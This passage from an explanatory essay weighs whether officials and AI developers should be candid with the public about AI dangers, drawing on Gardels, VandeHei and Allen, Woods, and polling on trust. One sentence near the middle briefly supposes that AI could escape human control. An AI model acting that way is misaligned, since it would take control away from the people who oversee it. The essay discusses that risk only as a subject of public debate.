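Thompson's test also distinguishes between governments that withhold similar material. Britain's AI Security Institute says openly that some of its work is too sensitive to publish, whereas officials neither announced nor explained the halt at CAISI, which left the public no official reasons to debate. The White House's index of withheld records partly meets Thompson's standard. But it came only after a lawsuit, and a phrase such as "national security" gives the public little to discuss unless officials also explain the danger.

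### Does admitting the danger frighten people?

Nathan Gardels, the editor of the magazine Noema, claims in the title of his September essay that conceding AI's dangers makes the public more anxious. He welcomes Amodei's call for a slowdown and does not argue for silence. But he doubts that anyone can develop and enforce adequate safeguards, so he has reason to think that the admission alone would comfort nobody.

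Events that month gave him some support, since one employee's frightening claim seems to have moved politicians more than a documented attack had. Coxon's main post received 142 million views within about two days, and members of Congress from both parties responded. Even Senator Ted Cruz, who usually stresses beating China, called the risks "dangerous and frightening". The week before, Irwin had found that requests for hearings on the Hugging Face attack were making no progress, though Congress was partly in recess then, which weakens the comparison.

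VandeHei and Allen drew the opposite lesson in their November column, urging leaders to "level with the American public" almost every day about the good and the bad. They fear that if officials wait for an attack on the electricity grid, people really will panic and politicians will pass rushed, emotional laws. Some of their evidence is thin. They cite frequent failures at airports and banks without showing that AI caused them. They also write that Trump's top cyber officials privately agree that the problem demands fast action. That would contradict the president's public posts, but VandeHei and Allen don't name the officials or say how likely those officials think a disaster is.

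Gardels and the Axios writers could both be right. Candour about AI might make people more worried but also more trusting, much as candour about vaccines made people warier of them but more trusting of health authorities. Public anxiety is a reason for silence only to the extent that it leads to harm.

Alarm about AI could also cause different harm from alarm about a reactor accident, where people fleeing can block roads. People worried about AI could refuse useful tools, sell shares, oppose data centres or demand badly written laws, and some of that would be expensive. But worried hospital managers might also repair their software sooner. A government can include this kind of practical advice in a warning, but if a developer issues the warning, people will likely ask why it is still building the technology. Individuals can do little about the risk that AI escapes human control except put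 pressure on politicians, so the main argument for candour about that risk is their right to do so.

Polls suggest that many Americans were worried before any of this. In The Manila Times, Ngaire Woods, who heads Oxford University's school of government, cites Pew Research Center surveys in which the share of Americans more concerned than excited about AI rose from 37 per cent in 2021 to 52 per cent in 2023. ChatGPT and the first open letters about extinction appeared in that period, so the figures cannot show whether people were reacting to the technology or to the warnings.

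Woods argues that attitudes to AI depend heavily on trust in the institutions that control it. In Edelman's 2026 survey, 39 per cent of American respondents said they trusted their government to do what is right. In South Korea, India, Nigeria and Sweden, where people are more excited about AI, at least half did. Four countries are too few to establish a pattern, and they differ from the United States in many other ways. The question was also about government in general, and someone who distrusts the government on taxes may still believe its warnings about hacking.

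If trust in the government on AI is anywhere near that low, an official statement without evidence will leave many people unconvinced, whether it is meant to calm or to warn them. Believing published test results takes less trust, because universities, companies and other countries' testers can repeat many of the tests once a model is on sale.
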